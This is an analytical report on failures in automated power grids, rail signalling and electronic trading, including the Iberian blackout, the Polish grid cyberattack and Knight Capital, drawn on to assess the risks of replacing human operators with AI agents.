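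Technicians had to visit most of the sites, because remote maintenance was often possible only at much larger installations. According to the study, they would convert 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month for about three years, at a total cost of €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per installation. The government made the retrofit compulsory, and in December 2014 the cabinet adopted a similar requirement for about 21,000 plants with the 49.5 Hz problem.

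A large amount of generation elsewhere still had the old settings. In 2014 ENTSO-E estimated that, even after the German and Italian retrofits, 8.2 gigawatts of small generators in continental Europe would disconnect at 50.2 Hz, more than the safe limit of about 6 gigawatts. Another 10 gigawatts would disconnect between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz, where the limit was about 3 gigawatts.

Engineers found the German defect by calculation before it caused a blackout, but they could do so only because the rule was a published number. A learned model might have a similar threshold that nobody wrote down, such as a combination of readings at which every copy stops exporting power. However, its developers might be able to correct it over the internet, without three years of site visits.

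### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, concluded in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the same attackers also struck a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers did not try to profit, and CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson.

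A wind or solar farm delivers its power through a substation, which raises the voltage for the regional grid. These substations usually have no staff. The regional grid company monitors and controls them remotely, and maintenance firms often log in remotely too. Remote access saves many trips to the site, but it also lets an intruder with the right password get in without going there.

At every farm attacked, the device that guarded remote access was reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second proof of identity. CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them. It doesn't claim that this happened, because the attackers wiped the devices and investigators couldn't recover complete logs. Inside the substations, controllers and other equipment from several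 manufacturers still had their default passwords. The attackers used these to disable the controllers through which the grid company communicated with each farm. Some of the destruction appears to have been automated.

The grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. No customers lost power, unlike in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but says even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

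How serious a shared password is therefore depends less on the number of sites than on the total generating capacity it gives access to, compared with how much the grid can lose at once. The 30 Polish farms fell below that limit, whereas the German solar installations exceeded theirs about threefold. The comparison also has to allow for the worst hour of the year, since an attacker can choose when to act.

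In some substations the attackers also destroyed data on the computers that show visiting staff the state of the equipment. These computers had a default administrator password too. When the attackers found one with a different password, they tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. This is rare direct evidence that a small difference between sites can limit an attack, although CERT Polska doesn't say how many computers were spared this way. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* summarises a conclusion by US agencies that default passwords are a problem with many vendors' products, and that companies should change them immediately and require suppliers to do so in future.

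It is hard to tell how much difference staff at the substations would have made. They couldn't have prevented a remote login, but they might have noticed the equipment failing and started repairs sooner. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, provides some evidence from a site that did have staff, a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. At about seven on the morning of the incident, attackers stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment system. By about half past seven, the operators had begun to reset the controllers and reload their programs from backups, while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

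The operators restored the plant well but misjudged why it had stopped. Maintenance was under way at the time, so the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents that day. Resetting the controllers had erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

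The attackers had entered through a wind farm. From there they reached a private mobile network that the regional grid company uses to communicate with equipment at many sites, and through that network they reached a controller at the heat plant. The network's settings allowed any device on it to connect to any other. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. It advises companies that can't check the configuration of such a network to trust it no more than the internet.

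If the heat plant had listed what it shared with other sites, it might easily have left out the wind farm, because the two were linked through a third company's network. The hypothetical company with 20 control rooms could miss a similar link if its vendor connected the agents to a maintenance network that also served other customers.

Remote access and copied passwords made the farms vulnerable without any AI. Companies tend to introduce both when they take people away from a site. An AI agent that works in many places needs accounts in all of them, so replacing operators could increase this risk even if the agent never made a mistake. The company can avoid much of the increase by giving each room's agent its own credentials.

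### Slow hands and fast relays in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply within about 90 seconds. More than 50 million people were without power, some for as long as 16 hours. The blackout is evidence both for automation and of its risks, because dispatchers switched some equipment too slowly and automatic devices disconnected generators too readily.

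The problem was voltage, which, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. Equipment disconnects to protect itself if the voltage gets too high. Engineers control voltage through reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Devices that absorb reactive power lower it, including shunt reactors, which are large coils that Spanish dispatchers connect and disconnect by hand.

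Conventional power stations can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Spanish wind and solar plants mostly absorbed it in proportion to the power they generated, as the rules required. When a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high.

In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid twice, first for five minutes and then for three. Dispatchers followed measures agreed in advance by the Spanish and French grid companies, reducing exports to France and reconnecting power lines. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage, because the lines were now more lightly loaded. Dispatchers had also disconnected some reactors when the swings temporarily pulled the voltage down. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US Electric Power Research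 Institute (EPRI), counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, dispatchers disconnected 17 reactors.

A panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators investigated the blackout. According to the briefing on its findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, when the voltage began to rise quickly. Dispatchers couldn't connect the rest in time. The first large disconnection came less than a minute later.

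| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe only 22 seconds after the first of these events. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. As with the German inverters, devices that protected individual units made conditions worse for the others.

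The margin for error was already small. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with a limit of 420 elsewhere in Europe, while some generators were allowed to disconnect above 435. Some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike. Small rooftop systems, which grid companies could neither monitor nor control, also disconnected.

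Last-resort protection also failed, although it worked as designed. Once enough generation had disconnected, the frequency fell and automatic load shedding began to cut off customers. That is the right response to a shortage of power, but it left the lines carrying even less, which raised the voltage again and disconnected more generators, as Janusz Bialek of Imperial College London explains in *Iberian blackout*. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, all the demand in both countries, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Portugal lost power because it was connected to Spain. According to Bialek, it required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage and had no voltage problem of its own.

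Who was at fault is still in dispute. The Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica (2026), reads the panel's report as clearing it of blame. It points to at least nine incorrect disconnections by generators and says the rules require a grid to withstand the failure of any one element, not nine. Red Eléctrica has a stake in that reading, and Bialek reports that Spain's regulator opened a case against both it and power companies in April 2026. The panel did find that several conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than they should have. But the nine disconnections weren't independent, because the same rising voltage lay behind them. A grid that can survive any single failure is well protected against independent failures but much less so against failures caused by shared settings.

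Automatic switching of the reactors might have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and the panel recommended automatic control. France already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, so its criticisms of the Spanish dispatchers call for some caution, but the Swedish example doesn't depend on who was to blame in Spain.

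Automatic reactors could also create a new shared failure. If they all connected at the same voltage, they might pull it down too far and then all disconnect again. EPRI notes that designers have to choose the devices' size and location carefully to avoid this. Designers could also spread the thresholds, as the Germans did with their inverters.

None of this needs AI, since a controller can measure the local voltage and connect a reactor at a set level. Such a controller is far easier to test than a learned model, and a company should compare simple alternatives like this with an AI agent. An agent might have contributed more in the hours before the collapse. Voltages had been fluctuating markedly since 10:30. EPRI says that the number of power stations scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, and that one had become unavailable the night before and was not replaced. In recorded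 calls, dispatchers discussed the lack of such plants in the south but said that the market's order of dispatch, which favours the cheapest plants, made it difficult to start more. Red Eléctrica maintains that its plan for the day met all the security criteria.

An AI adviser might have noticed that each step taken to counter the power swings was using up the margin for voltage control. EPRI points out that the usual software for checking the state of a grid runs every five to fifteen minutes, so dispatchers who act quickly can get ahead of it. Faster software would help. But the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the steps that raised the voltage were part of an established procedure. An agent trained to follow that procedure would probably have taken the same steps, only sooner. This was also the first European blackout caused by excessive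 voltage, so the agent would have had no earlier one to learn from. The case is good evidence for automating the reactors, but much weaker evidence about whether to replace the dispatchers.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should first ask which readings would make every unit do the same thing, and how much supply would change at that moment. In the 20-room example, suppose each agent hands control to its dispatcher when alarms exceed 500 an hour. This rule is sensible for a single room, but a regional storm could make all 20 agents hand over within minutes, and 20 dispatchers would then call the same few engineers and repair crews. The company could have some agents hand over earlier, or have agents hand over one task at a time.

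An action that is safe for one unit may be unsafe for the system if every unit takes it at once. Disconnecting protects a generator, and stopping may be the safest thing for one agent that has lost its data. But if all 20 agents stopped halfway through their jobs, some lines would be out of service with no backup. The vendor's tests cover only a single agent, so the company needs to simulate the whole region with every agent stopped at once. The simulation should include the last-resort protection, because a measure designed for a power shortage may make a different problem worse.

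For each password, network and update channel, the assessor should ask how many customers an intruder could cut off through it, including any reached through other companies' networks. An intruder with a login that works in all 20 rooms could cut off two million people, compared with 100,000 if each room had its own login. Ideally, the assessor would also ask the vendor to prove that an agent in one room can't reach equipment in another.

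If a failure could spread as fast as the 22-second Iberian cascade, the assessor should first ask whether a fixed rule could act in time, and only then consider a learned model. The assessor should also find out what people could have done an hour earlier, when they still had time to think, and whether market rules or costs would have discouraged them.

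## Rail signalling: fewer collisions and wider stoppages

Unlike a power grid, a railway can stop in an emergency. A stationary train is in little danger if nearby trains stop too, so engineers design signalling to halt traffic when it detects a fault. Automatic equipment built on this principle has prevented many collisions. It has also allowed one supplier's mistake to halt trains across much of a country, and occasionally it has failed without stopping trains.

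### How signalling keeps trains apart

On many lines, signalling equipment locates trains by running a weak current through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, and the equipment treats a missing current as a train. A broken wire therefore normally makes the section look occupied and keeps the signal at its entrance at red. The interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. It also blocks routes into occupied sections, using the trains' locations and the position of the points, where tracks divide.

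Interlocking guards against signallers' mistakes but can't make a driver obey a red signal, which is the purpose of *automatic train protection*. A computer on the train calculates the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. It has to act early because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train at 160 km/h needs about four times as far to stop as one at 80 km/h. The calculation also depends on what the crew has entered about the train's weight, length and brakes. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, warns that the system can't supervise a train safely if someone has overstated its braking power.

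*In-cab signalling* replaces the signals beside the track with a screen in front of the driver. A control centre radios each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel to a certain point, and the speed limits on the way. Under the European version, ETCS, the driver usually still drives, but automatic train protection intervenes when the train is about to go too far or too fast.

### Collisions that automatic protection prevents

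The American system, Positive Train Control, can stop a train that is about to hit another, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch set the wrong way. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, said in its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) that it had investigated more than 150 accidents since 1969 that such a system could have prevented, in which almost 300 people died. CNN (2019) gives the agency's count as 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries over 50 years, or about six deaths a year.

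One of these accidents happened near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017. An Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve too fast and derailed onto a motorway, and three passengers died. The driver was on his first unsupervised passenger run over the route and barely knew the type of locomotive. The railway had opened the route before engineers finished installing Positive Train Control. The NTSB found that a working system would have intervened before the curve.

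The American count consists of judgements, made after each accident, about what a working system would have done. It doesn't measure what happened once the railroads had installed the system. The Independent reports that Congress extended the deadline for installation twice, finally to the end of 2020. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the count covers the target risk but leaves out countervailing risks, which here are any accidents that the equipment or its installation might cause.

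Britain has more evidence about results. It rejected full train protection for the whole network as too expensive and installed a cheaper system called TPWS, which brakes a train at selected signals if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Engineers finished installing it in 2003 and eventually fitted it to about 13,000 signals, or 42 percent of the total, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). They concentrated on junctions, where a train that passes a red signal is most likely to collide with another.

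ORR estimates that TPWS removed about 85 percent of the risk from trains passing red signals on the main lines. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, gives a 60 percent reduction, but for a wider group of risks that includes speeding and running into buffer stops. Other changes may account for part of the reduction. The Train Protection Strategy Group attributes the fall in red-signal risk between 2003 and 2008 to TPWS, the withdrawal of old Mark 1 carriages, and an industry-wide effort to deal with the problem. The risk then levelled off. It was 53 percent of its 2006 level at the end of 2009 and 61 percent five years later. RSSB's figure for 2024/25 is 52 percent, although a few serious cases can change it substantially.

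Drivers still passed red signals 306 times in 2024/25, 6 percent more than the year before and well above the low of 238 in the year to September 2012. The main benefit of TPWS is that few of these trains now reach a point where they could hit something. But drivers can weaken this protection by resetting the equipment after it stops them and carrying on without the signaller's permission, though newer versions make this less likely.

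Automatic braking also depends on the wheels gripping the rails. On 21 October 2024 two trains collided head-on near Talerddig in Wales, on a mostly single-track line with in-cab signalling, and a passenger died. One train should have waited in a passing loop but ran about 1,080 metres past its stopping point. Its brakes were on as it ran downhill towards the collision, but it didn't slow down. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that the rails were slippery and that neither of the train's two systems for dropping sand to improve grip had worked. The automatic one probably had an electrical fault, and the driver hadn't switched on the other.

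The Talerddig accident was Britain's first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years. A later version of ORR's chapter *Command, control and signalling* nevertheless says that, since the 1999 safety regulations took effect, nobody has died on the main lines because a train passed a red signal. Talerddig had no physical signal to pass, only the end of a movement authority, but RSSB treats the accident as the same kind of event. Even with this accident, the safety record is very good.

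### The Polish stoppage of 17 March 2022

On many Polish main lines, staff in local control centres set signals and points by computer, with each centre covering from a dozen to several dozen kilometres of track. At about four in the morning on 17 March 2022, equipment failed in 19 of the country's 33 centres. The failed equipment all came from one manufacturer, Alstom, according to the railway's deputy head, cited in Gazeta Pielgrzyma's *Przywrócono ruch części pociągów. PKP dalej walczy z usterkami*. The same error appeared in other countries that day.

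Russia had invaded Ukraine three weeks earlier, and Poland was on alert for cyberattacks, but Alstom ruled one out. In a statement carried by Radio Kielce (2022), it blamed an error in how the system formatted time, which it called a known phenomenon. Poland's audit office, NIK, gives a slightly different account. According to its report on how the railways manage crises, *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), the supplier had loaded a software update that made the systems code the date wrongly.

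The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different precautions. If an update caused the failure immediately, the railway could have limited the damage by installing it in one centre first. If the error had no effect until a particular date, a gradual installation would have made no difference, because every centre's clock reached that date at the same time. Engineers could have found such an error by running a spare copy of the software with its clock set a few weeks ahead. A company with AI agents in 20 control rooms could run the same test cheaply.

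NIK counted 457 cancelled trains. Another 1,155 passenger trains ran late by a total of 63,809 minutes, and 173 freight trains by 64,770 minutes. On average, delayed passenger trains were 55 minutes late and delayed freight trains more than six hours late. These figures exclude the time lost by passengers whose trains were cancelled.

The figures for the extent of the failure are less consistent. NIK says it affected 1,123 kilometres of line, but the railway company, PKP PLK, said about 820 kilometres on the day, according to eglos.pl. NIK also says that traffic stopped on about 80 percent of the company's lines. However, NIK's *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (2024) notes that the company manages more than 18,500 kilometres, and 1,123 kilometres is only about 6 percent of that. A blocked main line delays trains far beyond it, which may explain part of the gap. The estimates of 820 and 1,123 kilometres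 are a better guide to how much equipment failed.

The failure was sudden, but recovery took most of the day. Some centres were working again before 11 a.m., and ten were controlling trains by early afternoon. Five still needed repair at 3 p.m., according to Info Iława. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, the audit office's English summary, reports that PKP PLK didn't tell the rail regulator in advance about recovery measures that could disrupt traffic on nearly the whole network. The infrastructure minister never classified the breakdown as a crisis, so the ministry's own emergency procedures didn't start.

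### What it costs to stop

Stopping is the usual safe state because it removes most of the energy that makes a collision deadly, and because a train can't swerve. It also gives staff time to find out what is wrong. But a train may stop between stations, where passengers can be stuck for hours without heating or a working toilet. Some may climb down onto the track, where they could touch a live rail or be hit by a train. Other travellers may drive instead, which is more dangerous. In March 2022 many refugees from Ukraine were also depending on Polish trains.

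Railways therefore try to get traffic moving before engineers have repaired the equipment. Signallers and drivers switch to using spoken and written instructions, a practice the industry calls degraded working. ORR considers this less reliable than normal signalling because it has few engineering controls and depends on people following procedures and communicating clearly. A signalling failure may therefore be most dangerous after trains start moving again.

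An accident at Cayce, South Carolina, in February 2018 shows how little protection remains when signals are suspended. The freight railroad CSX had suspended them there for engineering work, partly to prepare for Positive Train Control, and a dispatcher was authorising trains to use the main line. A freight crew moved its train into a siding and told the dispatcher that it no longer needed the main line, but the switch was still set for the siding. An Amtrak train ran into the siding and hit the freight train. The NTSB reports that two of Amtrak's crew died and 91 other people went to medical facilities. A working signal system would normally have detected the switch's position and shown a red signal, so the work to install a safer system contributed to the accident.

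Centralised control makes it harder to run trains when signalling equipment fails. Britain is moving much of its signalling into 12 large centres, and if equipment in one fails, a few signallers may have to talk to every driver over a wide area. They may also know less about each place. ORR describes a collision at Hockham Road in 2016, after a control centre had opened with four workstations instead of the recommended six. The supervisor didn't have a good enough view of the area, missed an approaching train and gave a tractor permission to cross the line. In a later chapter, ORR says that centralisation increases the potential impact of failures, and that railways should make sure new digital systems leave risks "reduced rather than displaced".

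Attackers can also easily exploit the safe state. Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop, which makes them brake when someone broadcasts a certain signal. Zubrzycka-Wasil notes that unauthorised broadcasts disrupted traffic between 2020 and 2023. A supplier that can make a vehicle stop for safety can also make it stop for other reasons. In a separate case, a maintenance company hired hackers to find out why 30 trains wouldn't run after servicing. They found software that could immobilise a train if it stood for more than ten days at certain locations, including competitors' workshops. The audit office hasn't investigated, and it remains only a suspicion that the manufacturer did this deliberately.

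### Failures that let trains keep moving

A wrong-side failure is a signalling equipment failure that lets trains continue into danger. Now that TPWS has reduced the risk from trains passing red signals, ORR considers wrong-side failures the main remaining signalling risk in Britain. They are rare, but some probably go unnoticed. In many older signal boxes, a signaller will notice that a track circuit has failed to detect a train only if they happen to be looking at the right part of the panel.

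RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a wrong-side failure in Wales, on the same network as Talerddig. Just after 11 pm on 19 October 2017, the computer that sends movement authorities restarted because it received a request for a train to use track already allocated to another. The designers had programmed it to restart in such cases as a precaution, and it did so 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased seven temporary speed limits, all set to give people at level crossings enough warning of a train. A second computer should have sent the limits back, but part of its software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

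The designers had wanted a human check on this transfer, so signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before trains could run again. But the part of the software that failed also supplied the data for the screen, which kept showing the limits from before the restart, marked with green flags. The signallers followed the procedure, saw that the limits matched the list and let the trains run.

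Three trains passed through the affected area the next morning, and no driver reported a problem. The fourth approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h where the limit should have been 30 km/h, and its driver reported that the display was wrong. Drivers receive weekly notices of temporary limits, so he had information that hadn't passed through the failed software. Nobody was hurt. Staff then ran the trains using spoken and written instructions until the afternoon.

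The signallers could not have caught this error because their check relied on the system it was meant to check. An analyst using SPAR-H and assuming high dependence would have expected them to catch about half of such errors. The drivers could have caught it, but three out of four said nothing. RAIB notes that railway staff rely heavily on the speeds the system displays, and that this may override what they remember from the notices. On a conventional line, trackside signs and magnets would also have warned the drivers. In-cab signalling had made those unnecessary, and without them any warning in the cab depended on the control centre.

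Reviewers missed the flaw partly because much of the safety evidence came from a French high-speed line that was planning to use similar software. French engineers later moved the speed limits into permanent memory for an unrelated reason, which also removed the weakness. The British reviewers didn't know about the change. An electricity company could make the same mistake if it approved an AI agent based on tests the vendor had run on another version.

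The Cambrian computer has kept its speed limits in permanent memory since May 2022. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, the regulator's follow-up letter, says that testing can't completely guarantee how software will behave. Trust in the new version therefore rests mainly on evidence that its developers followed the required standards. Those standards require each step of development to be checked against a written specification, which would be hard to do for a learned model. Some functions can have simpler safeguards. On HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, staff can set a speed limit with a padlocked switch in a local signalling room, and restarting the computers doesn't affect the limit.

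On 22 June 2009, a wrong-side failure in Washington, DC, caused a Metro train under automatic control to run into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The track circuit under the stationary train had failed to detect it because a stray signal inside the equipment resembled the current that indicates an empty track. The automatic system therefore kept signalling the following train to proceed. Its driver applied the emergency brake after the other train came into view, but too late. Technicians had replaced part of the circuit five days before the accident. Afterwards, the Metro returned to manual driving for years.

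The detection equipment had no independent check. Automatic train protection couldn't help because it used the same false report of an empty track. The driver could see the danger but had only seconds to act.

### Effects on deaths and on disruption

The cases suggest that automatic protection reduces deaths overall. If Positive Train Control prevented all six deaths a year in the American count, automatic equipment would have to cause an accident as bad as Washington's every 18 months to cancel the benefit, and nothing in the record suggests that it does. The British evidence also points to a large reduction, even if TPWS accounts for only part of it. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) says that British railways have become safer over 20 years "by virtually all significant measures", though that reflects many other improvements too.

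However, most of this evidence concerns equipment that checks a person's work. TPWS and Positive Train Control leave the driver in charge and intervene after certain mistakes, so a dangerous outcome usually requires both the driver and the equipment to fail. The figures are little help in judging what would happen if the driver or signaller were removed. An AI that replaced signallers could leave the interlocking and train protection in place, much as Thameslink did when it introduced automatic driving in central London in 2018. Most of the AI's routing mistakes would then cause delays instead of collisions. It could still cause an accident where those systems give little protection, for example by wrongly telling a farmer that it is safe to cross the line or wrongly authorising a train to move during degraded working. The rail industry requires a new system to be at least as safe as the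 old one, and showing this would require separate evidence about those tasks.

The effect on disruption is much less certain. Computerised control has clearly made very large stoppages possible. If each of Poland's 33 centres failed independently on one day in 1,000, three or more would fail on the same day only about once in 500 years, and 19 would practically never do so. But the Polish figures cover a single day, and there is no matching count of delays from the many small faults in older signal boxes. Modern equipment can warn of some faults before they stop trains, and traffic management software can reduce everyday delays. Total disruption may therefore have fallen even though the worst day has become worse. To find out, a railway would have to compare total delay from signalling faults before and after the change, over a period long enough to include a day like 17 March 2022.

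When a signalling computer fails, stopping the trains protects the passengers but delays them. If a grid company cut off power because its software had failed, the outage itself could kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating. The railways' success in turning dangerous failures into delays is therefore only weak evidence that a grid company could do the same.

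## Trading: faster errors and programs that react alike

A trading firm can stop its programs without cutting off electricity or stranding train passengers. But it still holds whatever the programs bought, and the market loses a buyer or seller, sometimes when other traders most need one. Software has carried out much of the trading on large exchanges for years, and regulators have published unusually detailed accounts of its failures.

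### A typing error at Citigroup

Automation has not ended typing errors. On 2 May 2022 a trader in Citigroup's London office meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British financial conduct regulator that fined the bank, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks in 13 countries.

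The order's value on the screen should have exposed the mistake. The software calculated it by multiplying the number of units by their price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked right, and continued. A warning also failed to show the order's total value because data was missing. It was one of 711 warnings in a single pop-up, which displayed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning the system let traders override. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

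By then, limits that no trader could override had blocked the largest orders. Further checks suspended many of the others once selling began.

| What happened | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on size blocked the order | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it because data were missing or a market was closed | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other checks suspended it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
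| Nothing had stopped it when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Buyers had already taken it | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The fixed limits and the later suspensions stopped more than 90 percent of the order by value. The program handling the rest was supposed to spread the sale over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part when the trader cancelled it after 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The Bank of England puts the combined British fines at £61.6 million.

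The staff monitoring trading performed worse than the limits. The team responsible was on leave, and its replacements received 284 alerts about very large orders but didn't pass them on. They phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software hid most of the alerts, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

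A fixed limit on an order's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had installed it in London. Another check suspended orders in a stock if its price moved by 15 percent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent during the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and didn't test how an order would pass through several of them.

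An AI agent might not have made the typing error, but using New York's limit in London would have been cheaper and much easier to test. The case also complicates the argument for keeping sites different, because London lacked a safeguard that the bank should have copied to every site.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Citigroup's software slowed down a person's mistake, but on 1 August 2012 software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sped one up. Knight's chief executive had signed a routine certification of the firm's controls that March. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

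Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

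In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

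At about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

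Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The trades also helped some other investors and hurt others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

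A second technician could have noticed the missing server. Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have been a more general safeguard. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. Somebody had to notice the excess on a screen that didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

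Two common precautions failed at Knight. The firm installed the code gradually, but the exchange's program began only on 1 August, so the first servers had presumably never processed a flagged order. The Polish railways would have had the same difficulty with an error that appeared only on a particular date. Knight also returned to the previous version, which is usually a sensible response to a bad update, but doing so spread the fault from one server to the others.

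The hypothetical company with 20 control rooms should therefore practice switching back to its old software before it needs to. It could also use separate equipment to count the agent's commands. If a ten-step switching job produced an eleventh command, the equipment could block it without working out why the agent had sent it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's losses began with a defect at one firm. The flash crash, in which American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, involved programs at many firms. They reacted to one another and to the same falling prices, and most apparently worked as intended.

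*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

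Linking sales to volume usually prevents a seller from overwhelming the market. But high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the E-minis and then traded them among themselves. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

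By 2:45:28, orders to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check what was happening. As with the German solar inverters, a precaution that made sense for each machine caused a shortage when many took it at once. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, some at a penny a share. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

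People still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the sale as legitimate and said it made up less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the fund's sales came while prices were rising. CME had a reason to defend its own market, but its figures are consistent with the joint report, which found that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Still, the fund's share of total sales understates its effect on the price, because the fund only sold, while high-frequency traders bought nearly as much as they sold.

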